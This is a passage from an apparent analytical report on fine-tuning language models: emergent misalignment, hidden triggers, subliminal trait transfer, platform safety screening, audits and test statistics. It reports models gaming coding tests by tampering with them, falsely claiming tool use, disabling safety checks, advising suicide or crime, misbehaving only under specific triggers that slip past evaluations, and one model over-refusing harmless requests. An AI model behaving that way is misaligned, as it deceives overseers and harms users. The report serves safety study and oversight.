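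Fine-tuning on secure code also changed the models in ways these scores don't measure. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. It chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. A customer that fine-tuned a model to write secure code would have no reason to expect this change.

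### A character the base model already knew

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They first reproduced the effect in GPT-4o using insecure code and bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each subject had 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer, but not on correct answers, made the model broadly misaligned. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

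Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. Subtle mistakes are also harder for customers to find when they check their own data.

Reinforcement training had a similar effect. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became increasingly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

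Wang and colleagues compared models before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of simpler patterns. One pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their harmful answers. In ordinary text, the pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

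One proposed explanation is that the base model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. Because villains are likely to give bad advice, training on bad advice would strengthen the model's tendency to imitate them, including their other habits. If this is right, the customer's examples select a character that the developer's training created.

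In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the base model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any narrow training, could predict how well aligned the tuned model's answers would be. This doesn't prove that the base model is at fault, but it does mean that the customer's file is not the whole explanation.

### Where the effect does not appear

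Emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on the original code. They counted a model as affected only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse on 240 new prompts than the version trained on secure code. This comparison excludes the damage that any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o was affected again. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both training runs.

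Three more models, including Llama-3.1-70B, became significantly misaligned in one training run but not the other. Each model's two runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples. Neither the developer nor the customer would normally regard the choice of seed as a safety decision.

Larger models were more susceptible to training on insecure code, and only models above 200 billion weights were affected consistently. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored worse on the same prompts. This is partly unsurprising because the prompts were about harm and safety, and the training had taught the models to be careless about both. A loss of truthfulness is better evidence of a change beyond the trained subject, but only seven of the 12 models became less truthful.

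Other experiments with bad advice have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which a model with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with ordinary chat. Of the six combinations, only Qwen3-8B with risky financial advice became significantly misaligned, at 18%. The financial advice had a negligible effect on Gemma, as did the medical and sports advice on Qwen.

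Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Models trained on insecure code usually learned the task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They had no intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they instead reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all the task performance.

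The argument for stopping training early is convincing for code but weaker for medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and no stopping point avoided it while preserving 90% of the learning. Early stopping also requires someone to know when to stop. A customer monitoring only its own task would see performance still improving, or at least not falling, and would have no reason to end the job.

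### Repairs that can hide the damage

Wang and colleagues found that a misaligned model was easy to repair. They took the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, though the advice was unrelated to programming.

Dubiński and colleagues later showed that further training on harmless data may not fully repair a misaligned model. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests yet still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data, for example by asking for the reply as a Python string.

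Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

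In another experiment, 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless chat. GPT-4o again seemed aligned on the standard questions, but when told to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment of this kind remained even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. The educational control from the original experiment was also less harmless than it had seemed, because GPT-4.1 trained on it became misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

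These findings make an earlier observation by Wang and colleagues more worrying. In their own mixtures, just 5% bad examples made the toxic persona more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. The increased activity may have been a sign of misbehaviour that the questions did not bring out.

Stopping training early has a similar limit. Under adversarial prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 with early stopping did about as well as its secure-code control, but Qwen3-235B with early stopping behaved much like its fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this as removing the effect from DeepSeek but only suppressing it in Qwen.

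Repairs to fine-tuned models make it harder to assign responsibility later. Suppose a platform adds safe examples to every customer's training job, and a bank's model then misbehaves only when a request resembles a forgotten part of the bank's training file. The bank supplied the bad examples, and the platform's repair made their effect harder to notice.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

In the experiments described so far, a careful enough reader could have found the insecure code or bad advice in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where even that reader would find nothing harmful in the data.

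*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet when asked for its favourite animal, it may name cats much more often than it did before training.

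Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passes from teacher to student mainly when the two share a base model. The numbers seem to carry small statistical traces of the teacher's weights, which affect a student that started with the same weights. A teacher could pass on misalignment as well as a harmless trait like a love of cats.

This matters because people often use a model to write training data. If the bank asks a tuned version of Llama to write sample complaint summaries and then trains another copy of Llama on them, the two models share a base, so the bank could read and approve every summary and still pass on a trait that none of them mentions. Harmless-looking data therefore doesn't prove that the customer wasn't responsible. It isn't evidence that the developer was, either, because the trait may have come from whoever instructed or tuned the model that wrote the summaries.

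Nief and colleagues also show that the effect is fragile. In their experiments it disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. With adapters, it depended heavily on the rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers with an adapter of rank 2, 50.4% with rank 32 and 22.0% with rank 256. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the rate for rank 32 fell to 12.9%.

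These results make accidental transfer less likely than the original report implied. But researchers reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains these models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply.

The fragility also adds possible causes, because whether the trait appears can depend on who wrote the examples, which base model the customer chose, what rank the platform set by default and which system prompt the customer later used. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own, so an investigator who looked only for the teacher's trait could miss the connection.

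### Tuned models that people have published

Laboratory experiments can't show what happens to models people tune for their own purposes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that developers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It compared eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the official chat model from each family, using 15 public benchmarks.

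On average the Llama versions scored 4.9 points lower on safety, out of 100. The Qwen versions scored 0.7 points higher. The averages conceal large differences:

| Published model | Change in safety score |
|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 |
| Llama: code-instruct | −3.1 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | −13.5 |
| Qwen: hh_harmful | −2.7 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 |

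A model's purpose did not reliably predict how fine-tuning changed its safety. Sushi-Coder, a coding model, lost far more safety than hh_harmful, whose name suggests training on harmful data. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points in safety, but its score for answering harmless requests fell by almost 30 points, so it seems to have become safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind. The score for answering harmless requests fell in all four Qwen versions, by 20 points on average.

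The averages are weak evidence about tuned models in general. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, and deliberately included some designed to be unsafe. The Llama group also includes the base model from before Meta's chat training, which nobody had fine-tuned for a task and had the lowest safety score of all. Without it, the average loss for Llama falls to about 3.1 points. All 12 models are also very small by current standards.

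Even so, the study shows that a developer's safety results do not reliably carry over to a tuned model. The tuned models' safety scores ranged from 14 points below to 18 points above those of the official chat models. Some tuned models are as safe as their base, but nobody can tell which ones from the base model's test results or from the stated purpose of the training.

### From artificial datasets to business records

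Researchers deliberately filled most of the alarming datasets with bad examples. Every answer in the insecure-code set has a flaw, and the bad advice came from a model instructed to give it. Few businesses would have 6,000 examples that are all wrong in the same way.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including flawed code from software projects and incorrect answers to maths problems. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The flawed data produced only slightly more misalignment than comparable good data, and it did not strongly activate the toxic persona. This is the best evidence that training on an ordinary archive with ordinary mistakes will not make a well-aligned model broadly misaligned.

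The proportion of mistakes also matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong, while with code it took 75%. A bank's archive of replies to customers presumably has a much lower error rate, although a small cluster of bad replies on one subject could perhaps have the same effect as the poisonous fish recipes.

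The base model may already be flawed before a customer tunes it. Wang and colleagues also tested an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to comply with every request. Before any further tuning, 7% of its answers were misaligned, and about half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Training it on harmless human-written data as much as tripled that rate. A customer who did the same would have worsened a problem they didn't create. OpenAI does not sell this version, but customers can download open-weight models whose makers removed the refusals.

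Reinforcement training may be the more realistic danger for a careful business, because a scoring rule can be wrong by accident. In OpenAI's experiments, a version of o3-mini learned to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. Its misalignment score on the main questions was zero, but it became more likely to claim it had used tools it did not have and to disable safety checks that blocked it. A bank that rewarded its model for closing complaints quickly could make a similar mistake, though nobody has run that experiment.

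Fine-tuning on ordinary business data, then, can realistically be expected to weaken a model's refusals somewhat, but is unlikely to cause broadly malicious behaviour. Weaker refusals still matter to a bank with a public chatbot, since some users will try to misuse it.

### Tracing a harmful answer to its cause

If a tuned model misbehaves, an investigator might want to find the training examples responsible. Reddy and colleagues tested this on models with emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers from a Qwen model and a Mistral model trained on the insecure code. They then used gradients to score how strongly each of the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples would push the model towards those answers.

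A perfect method would score every insecure example higher than every secure one. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral but 60.4% of the time for Qwen, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The method was the same for both, so how well an investigator can trace the harm also depends on the base model.

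A real investigation would probably be harder. The models had trained only on the insecure examples, whereas an investigator would need to find a few bad records in a file the model had trained on in full. The method also requires access to the weights, so only the developer can use it when the weights are secret.

Even perfect tracing would not settle how much the developer's model contributed. Replacing the insecure code with secure code would have prevented the misalignment of DeepSeek-V3.1. Keeping the insecure code but choosing one of the smaller models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested would also have prevented it. The customer's data and the developer's model were both necessary, and each one's share can't be found by subtraction. Going by the scores that Costa and Vicente report, the insecure code lowered the score by 28 points for GPT-4o and 52 for GPT-4.1.

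The assumption of traceability therefore fails more seriously here than it did in the Capital One case, where the events were clear and only the blame was in dispute. With a tuned model, anyone assigning blame would first have to establish how each party's contribution affected the model's behaviour. That would mean training the same base model on different data and different base models on the same data, and repeating each run several times because the random seed can change the result.

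## What the model developer and the platform can check

Tracing a harmful answer to its cause is slow and often inconclusive, so a company that sells fine-tuning has good reason to check a tuned model for problems before releasing it. A developer that tunes its own closed model can do this best, because it holds the base model, the training data and the tuned model, and serves every later request.

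OpenAI's fine-tuning service apparently withholds a model that it can't finish testing. A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, reproduces the log of a job that tuned GPT-4.1 mini. The service trained the model for 47 minutes and then began testing it against OpenAI's usage policies. One of the tests crashed three times, and the whole job failed.

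### Screening the training file

OpenAI rejects training files that it classifies as unsafe. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another forum post, a customer complains that the service rejected a file with no disallowed content, and that OpenAI has never clearly explained what triggers a rejection.

Microsoft screens files on Foundry for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models Microsoft let customers fine-tune. If the screen finds content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing.

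Microsoft's and OpenAI's screens can give different results for the same file. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a file that failed Microsoft's "responsible AI" check for violence but passed OpenAI's moderation tool. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), Microsoft's check rejected violent examples that Ayala's organisation needed to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the training job still failed.

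Screening also misses a lot. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the training data for eight deliberately harmful models through OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public dataset that they also used to train a harmless model. The flagged passages included a reflection on death.

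Screening for offensive content can't detect examples that weaken a model without looking harmful, such as the arithmetic problems that Reddy and colleagues noticed. *DataShield* (2026) proposes measuring each example's effect on the model instead. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to complying with requests, then calculates how far each example would push the model in that direction. This requires access to the weights, which only the developer or the platform has in a closed service.

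The developer and the platform have even less to screen in reinforcement training, because the customer supplies a grader instead of example answers, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. A reviewer could read the bank's rule for rewarding quickly closed complaints and find nothing wrong with it.

### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. Hate, sexual content, self-harm and sensitive data have two categories each. The other five are threatening harassment, violence, propaganda, help with illicit acts, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has a threshold, and if "too many" answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. A model can evidently pass with some failures, but OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test prompts.

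Microsoft's second check simulates a conversation with the tuned model and scores the answers in the same four categories used for the training file. Customers can't change the thresholds. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, last revised in October 2025, the service logs only whether the model was "deployable or not deployable".

That record protects the customer's data but is of little use after an incident. If the bank's model later encouraged someone to harm themselves, the log would show that the model had passed, but not whether it had come within one answer of failing or how its score compared with the base model's.

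Google leaves more of the checking to the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, evaluation after training is an optional preview feature, and the customer chooses what to measure, such as fluency in the sample code.

The evidence for AWS is more about models in use than tuned models awaiting release. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks on inputs and outputs, and says customers are responsible for the content they generate. When Bedrock began to offer tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, the model's developer, Anthropic, wrote in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". No developer can know this in advance about every file its customers will upload, because the effect of tuning varies so much with the data.

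### Monitoring after release

Once a tuned model is running, the company that serves it can examine requests and answers. Microsoft filters both in real time, for tuned models as well as base models. It also looks for recurring patterns that suggest abuse, and may have other AI models and, if necessary, Microsoft employees review a sample of a customer's traffic.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that sort requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning, and if it keeps sending them, usually for seven days, it loses access. Customers can attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. But OpenAI says these classifiers apply from GPT-5 onwards, and its tuning guides cover GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini. It isn't clear that the classifiers monitor any model tuned through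 OpenAI's service.

According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, Google's filters act as a barrier to harmful output but don't directly influence how the model behaves. Such a filter can still protect users after tuning has weakened a model's refusals, because it doesn't depend on the weights that changed.

Most of this monitoring is designed to detect people misusing a model. If the bank's chatbot gives reckless advice to a customer who asked an honest question about savings, neither the question nor the answer looks like abuse.

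### Behaviour outside the tested categories

The previous section described several kinds of bad behaviour after tuning. This table compares them with the categories that OpenAI and Microsoft test before release. OpenAI publishes only a one-line description of each category, so the classification is approximate.

| Behaviour after tuning | OpenAI's 13 categories | Microsoft's four categories |
|---|---|---|
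| Helping with crimes | Covered | Only if the answer is violent, sexual, hateful or about self-harm |
| Encouraging suicide | Covered | Covered |
| Praising Nazis | Covered | Probably covered |
| Reckless medical or financial advice | Covered if it violates OpenAI's policies | Mostly outside |
| Insecure code | Outside | Outside |
| Lying about facts or about tools used | Outside | Outside |
| Disabling safety checks or tampering with tests | Outside | Outside |

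The tests work best on content that a reader can recognise as harmful from the text alone. A grader can't recognise bad investment advice without knowing about investments and the person asking, or a lie about using a tool without knowing what the model did. And a model that only answers questions in a simulated conversation has no opportunity to disable anything.

OpenAI's "advice" category might catch some bad advice, but OpenAI defines it only as "Advice or guidance that violates our policies". A wrong answer about car maintenance probably violates no policy, although training on such answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The misalignment might still show up in other categories, which would make the tests more useful than the table suggests. The tests would be less likely to catch the o3-mini model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, because ordinary questions didn't reveal its misbehaviour.

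### How much a clean test run proves

Even in the categories that a service does test, passing puts only a limit on how often the model fails. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

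A model with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a run with no failures. Drug-safety specialists call this result the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Multiplying the bound by the number of requests gives the number of bad answers that could still occur after a test run with no failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to convert a measured failure rate into an expected number of failures.

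| Test prompts, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Bad answers still possible in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 330 | 0.91% | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The second row is the number of harmful requests Qi and colleagues used. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They also assume no failures, though a service with pass thresholds may allow some. If 10 of 1,000 answers failed and the threshold allowed it, the upper limit would be about 1.7%, or 17,000 bad answers in a million.

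Clean results are still good evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model with one that fails half as often. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the safer model would have a clean run 77% of the time and the other 59%, so a clean run hardly helps to tell them apart. Whether 520 prompts are enough therefore depends on what failure rate the bank can tolerate.

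The same difficulty affects comparisons between a tuned model and its base. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords and similar tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either model, which was too few to tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts in total to show that it had.

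Their alternative needs far fewer. At each step of an answer, the software compares the probabilities that the base model M and the tuned model N give to every possible next piece of text. It then samples from an artificial model defined by

log p = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) + constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the tuned model, and 0 gives the base model. Larger values go beyond the base model, reversing the effect of tuning until the failure becomes common enough to count. The method then uses the sampled failures to estimate how the failure rate changes with α and projects the rate back to the real models. With at most about 1,000 labelled answers, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement in 37 of 41 tests.

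This works when someone has already specified the failure and training was meant to make it rarer. A bank worried about side effects doesn't know which failure to look for. The method also requires the full next-token probabilities from both models, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers generally don't.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. Its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk in 90,000.

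All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real use, which is hard to ensure for a tuned model. For example, a thousand clean answers about road trips from the model trained on poisonous fish recipes would not show how it answers questions about fishing trips. The tests also need to allow for chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict from testing Llama 3.1 8B once per prompt differed from the majority verdict over 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts.

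### Automated audits of tuning jobs

Egler and colleagues built an auditor, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, that can adapt to what is in the customer's file, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. It could read the training data, prompt the base and tuned models side by side, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and write its own variations. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

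The researchers tested the auditor on the eight harmful models and on five models tuned on harmless data, with 20 audits of each. All 13 had been tuned through OpenAI's service and had passed its existing checks. With every tool available, the auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected 19.4% using only the standard requests and 23.1% using only the training data. Much of the improvement came from using the training data to decide what to ask the model.

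The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. It would also be too high for a large service if harmful jobs are rare. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A person would have to review all the flagged jobs, or the service would turn away many innocent customers.

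Combining audits improved detection. When a second auditor reviewed ten earlier audits and then investigated further, it detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single auditor with the same tools detected 5.6%.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model tuned on text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use. The auditor also gave high scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease, because it mistook the data for medical misinformation. Egler and colleagues say that subtle, unintended loss of safety after harmless training remains a challenge for the auditor. This case matters most to an ordinary business, and it has no clear line between a correct warning and a false alarm.

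Determined customers can still get harmful models past checks of this kind.

Later research has focused on comparing the original and tuned models directly, an approach called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the pieces of text whose probability changed most during tuning, and can find signs of a change even in text unrelated to it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the weights to rank words by how strongly tuning taught the model to respond to them. It tests this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with deliberately hidden behaviour, but describes its score as a measure for comparing methods, "not a detector".

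These comparisons can miss the changes they are meant to detect. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods correctly found that a misaligned Qwen model gave harmful and risky advice, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They found that the Gemma model gave shorter, less detailed answers, which was true but only a side effect of the training. The assumption about gender would matter to a bank if it changed the advice customers received.

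### Privacy and unknown uses

A platform could monitor more closely if it kept more data, but business customers want it to keep less. Microsoft promises that prompts, answers and training data are not available to OpenAI or to the other developers whose models it sells directly. So when the bank tunes an OpenAI model on Foundry, OpenAI can't see the training data or how the tuned model behaves.

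Some customers can also apply to have Microsoft reduce its monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their traffic for human review, though automated review may continue. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. A bank with strict confidentiality rules is a likely applicant, even though its model might handle the most sensitive conversations.

AWS's retention rules on Bedrock differ by model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for the same period, with a temporary exception for some customers. AWS doesn't share the retained traffic with the model developers. The rule for OpenAI's models exempts the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. AWS runs these models too, so it could apply the same rule but chooses to monitor them less.

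Even with more data, the platform would not know what the model is for. A suggestion to buy a volatile stock might be acceptable from a tool for professional traders but reckless from a chatbot for pensioners. Ayala's violent examples were necessary for a classifier but would be alarming in a general assistant's training file. OpenAI therefore tells customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model is appropriate for their use.

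The service is the only party that can test the weights directly or block a closed model before release, so it should be responsible for doing those things well. It can't be responsible for whether a model suits a purpose it doesn't know about, when it has also promised not to examine the customer's data. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences, therefore goes too far in saying that the service has "complete responsibility for ensuring safety" when customers upload data and the service trains and hosts the model.

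### What each party can see

The table shows who can inspect a tuned model under the three arrangements described earlier, with closed models on another company's cloud as a separate case.

| Arrangement | Training file | Tuned model | Requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's service | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| OpenAI's model on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, with less review for approved customers |
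| Open-weight model, managed platform | Platform | Platform | Platform, unless the customer runs the adapter elsewhere |
| Open-weight model, rented machines | Customer only | Customer only | Customer only |

The developer of the base model has no role after the first row. On a managed platform, the platform's operator could run checks instead, but it didn't train the base model and may know little about its weaknesses. It also can no longer see the model if the customer takes the adapter elsewhere. With Microsoft's serverless tuning, the tuned model is exclusive to the customer, but the customer can't download it. On a rented machine, the cloud company has no role in checking the model.

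The developer of an open-weight model can therefore test only before release. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open-weight models meant for classifying content. OpenAI also tested them as chatbots, a use it did not intend, because anyone who downloaded them could use them that way. Such testing is sensible, but a developer can try only a few of the changes that thousands of customers might make and will never see most of the results.

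### A separate audit for every tuned model

One audit of a data centre could serve thousands of customers because what it checked was assumed to be the same for all of them. OpenAI's and Microsoft's procedures show that this doesn't work for fine-tuned models, because both companies test each new model even though they have already tested its base. Customers can share the test procedure, but each result applies to only one set of weights. It no longer applies once the customer trains again, even on the same file, because a different random seed can change the outcome.

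One training job can also produce several models. OpenAI saves a usable copy, called a checkpoint, after each of the last three passes through the training data. A customer who wants to stop training early to avoid misalignment might choose an earlier checkpoint over the final version. OpenAI says it assesses "the resulting model" but doesn't make clear whether this includes the earlier checkpoints.

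A simple audit by Egler and colleagues' system cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself, so cost is not the main obstacle to auditing every job. More thorough audits cost more. These audits are a reasonable way to search for obvious problems, but showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 answers without a failure. The platform would have to repeat that test for each customer's model.

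## What the customer can check

A customer can't repeat the developer's tests, but it has information that the developer lacks. The bank knows what is in its complaint summaries, what the tuned model is for and who will read its answers. It also hears about bad answers first, because its users complain to it.

The bank usually can't see the text the developer used to train the base model, or the later training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the tuned model passes the developer's checks, the bank doesn't know by how much. On a closed service, the bank can't see the weights either.

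When a tuning job finishes, OpenAI gives the customer an identifier for the model, the random seed, a few training settings and some measurements. One example in its guide shows a token accuracy of 0.874, meaning the model correctly predicted 87.4% of the pieces of text in the customer's sample answers. A model can score well on this measure even if tuning has made it worse at things the samples don't cover.

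OpenAI also advises customers to hold back some of their data before training and use it to compare the tuned model with the base model. The comparison shows whether tuning improved performance on the task. It is unlikely to reveal changes outside the task, because the bank's held-back data would also be complaint summaries.

### A check that changed its answer

*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a customer who tuned GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The model failed OpenAI's safety evaluation. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed, using the same seed and settings, and that model failed too. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

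Although the customer had kept everything it controlled the same, it couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed its test prompts, grader or thresholds, or whether the second training run had turned out slightly differently. In another post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file even though its public moderation tool had flagged almost nothing in it, and asks whether OpenAI applies a hidden threshold to the file as a whole.

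Two forum posts show that a customer can't assume a pass reflects a fixed standard or learn much from a failure, though they can't show how common such problems are.

### The same prompts for both models

The most useful test a customer can run is to give the base model and the tuned model the same prompts, with the same system prompt, and grade both sets of answers by the same standard. The customer can do this without the weights or the developer's help.

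Suppose the bank tries 1,000 prompts on both models. The base model fails on 2 and the tuned model fails on 14, with one prompt failing on both.

| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model passes | 985 | 13 |
| Base model fails | 1 | 1 |

The two models got the same result on 986 prompts, which therefore don't help to show which model is worse. On the other 14, tuning introduced 13 failures and repaired one. If tuning had made no real difference, each of these 14 disagreements would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 13 going against the tuned model would be

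(14 + 1)/2¹⁴ = 15/16,384 ≈ 0.0009.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p of about 0.002, so the bank can reasonably conclude that the tuned model is worse on prompts of this kind.

This is an exact form of McNemar's test (1947). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. The paper tests only for deterioration, so it doesn't double the probability. The bank should double it, because tuning can also make a model safer.

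The advantage of pairing is clearest when both models fail often. Suppose the base had failed 102 prompts and the tuned model 114, with 101 failures in common. There would again be 13 new failures and one repair, so p would still be about 0.002. Treating the two totals as results from separate sets of prompts would give a p of about 0.39, which is not good evidence of a difference.

In the original example, the tuned model failed 12 more prompts per 1,000 than the base model, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19. If the prompts resembled real use, that interval would mean 5,000 to 19,000 extra bad answers per million requests.

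The test can also miss a real decline. Even if tuning fixed no earlier failures, the bank would need at least six new ones for p to fall below 0.05. If tuning made one answer in 1,000 go wrong, the bank would expect only one new failure among its 1,000 prompts.

### Getting a fair comparison

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, uses the same test and identifies correlated behaviour as the main risk to this assumption. For example, if the bank wrote 100 questions in ten versions each, all 13 new failures might come from just two questions. The p-value would then make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

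Individual results can also vary by chance. Kübler and colleagues note that a model may answer the same prompt differently depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests it is processing, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The bank can measure this by running the base model twice on the same prompts and counting how many verdicts change. If almost as many change between those two runs as between the base and tuned models, the bank needs more prompts or several answers to each.

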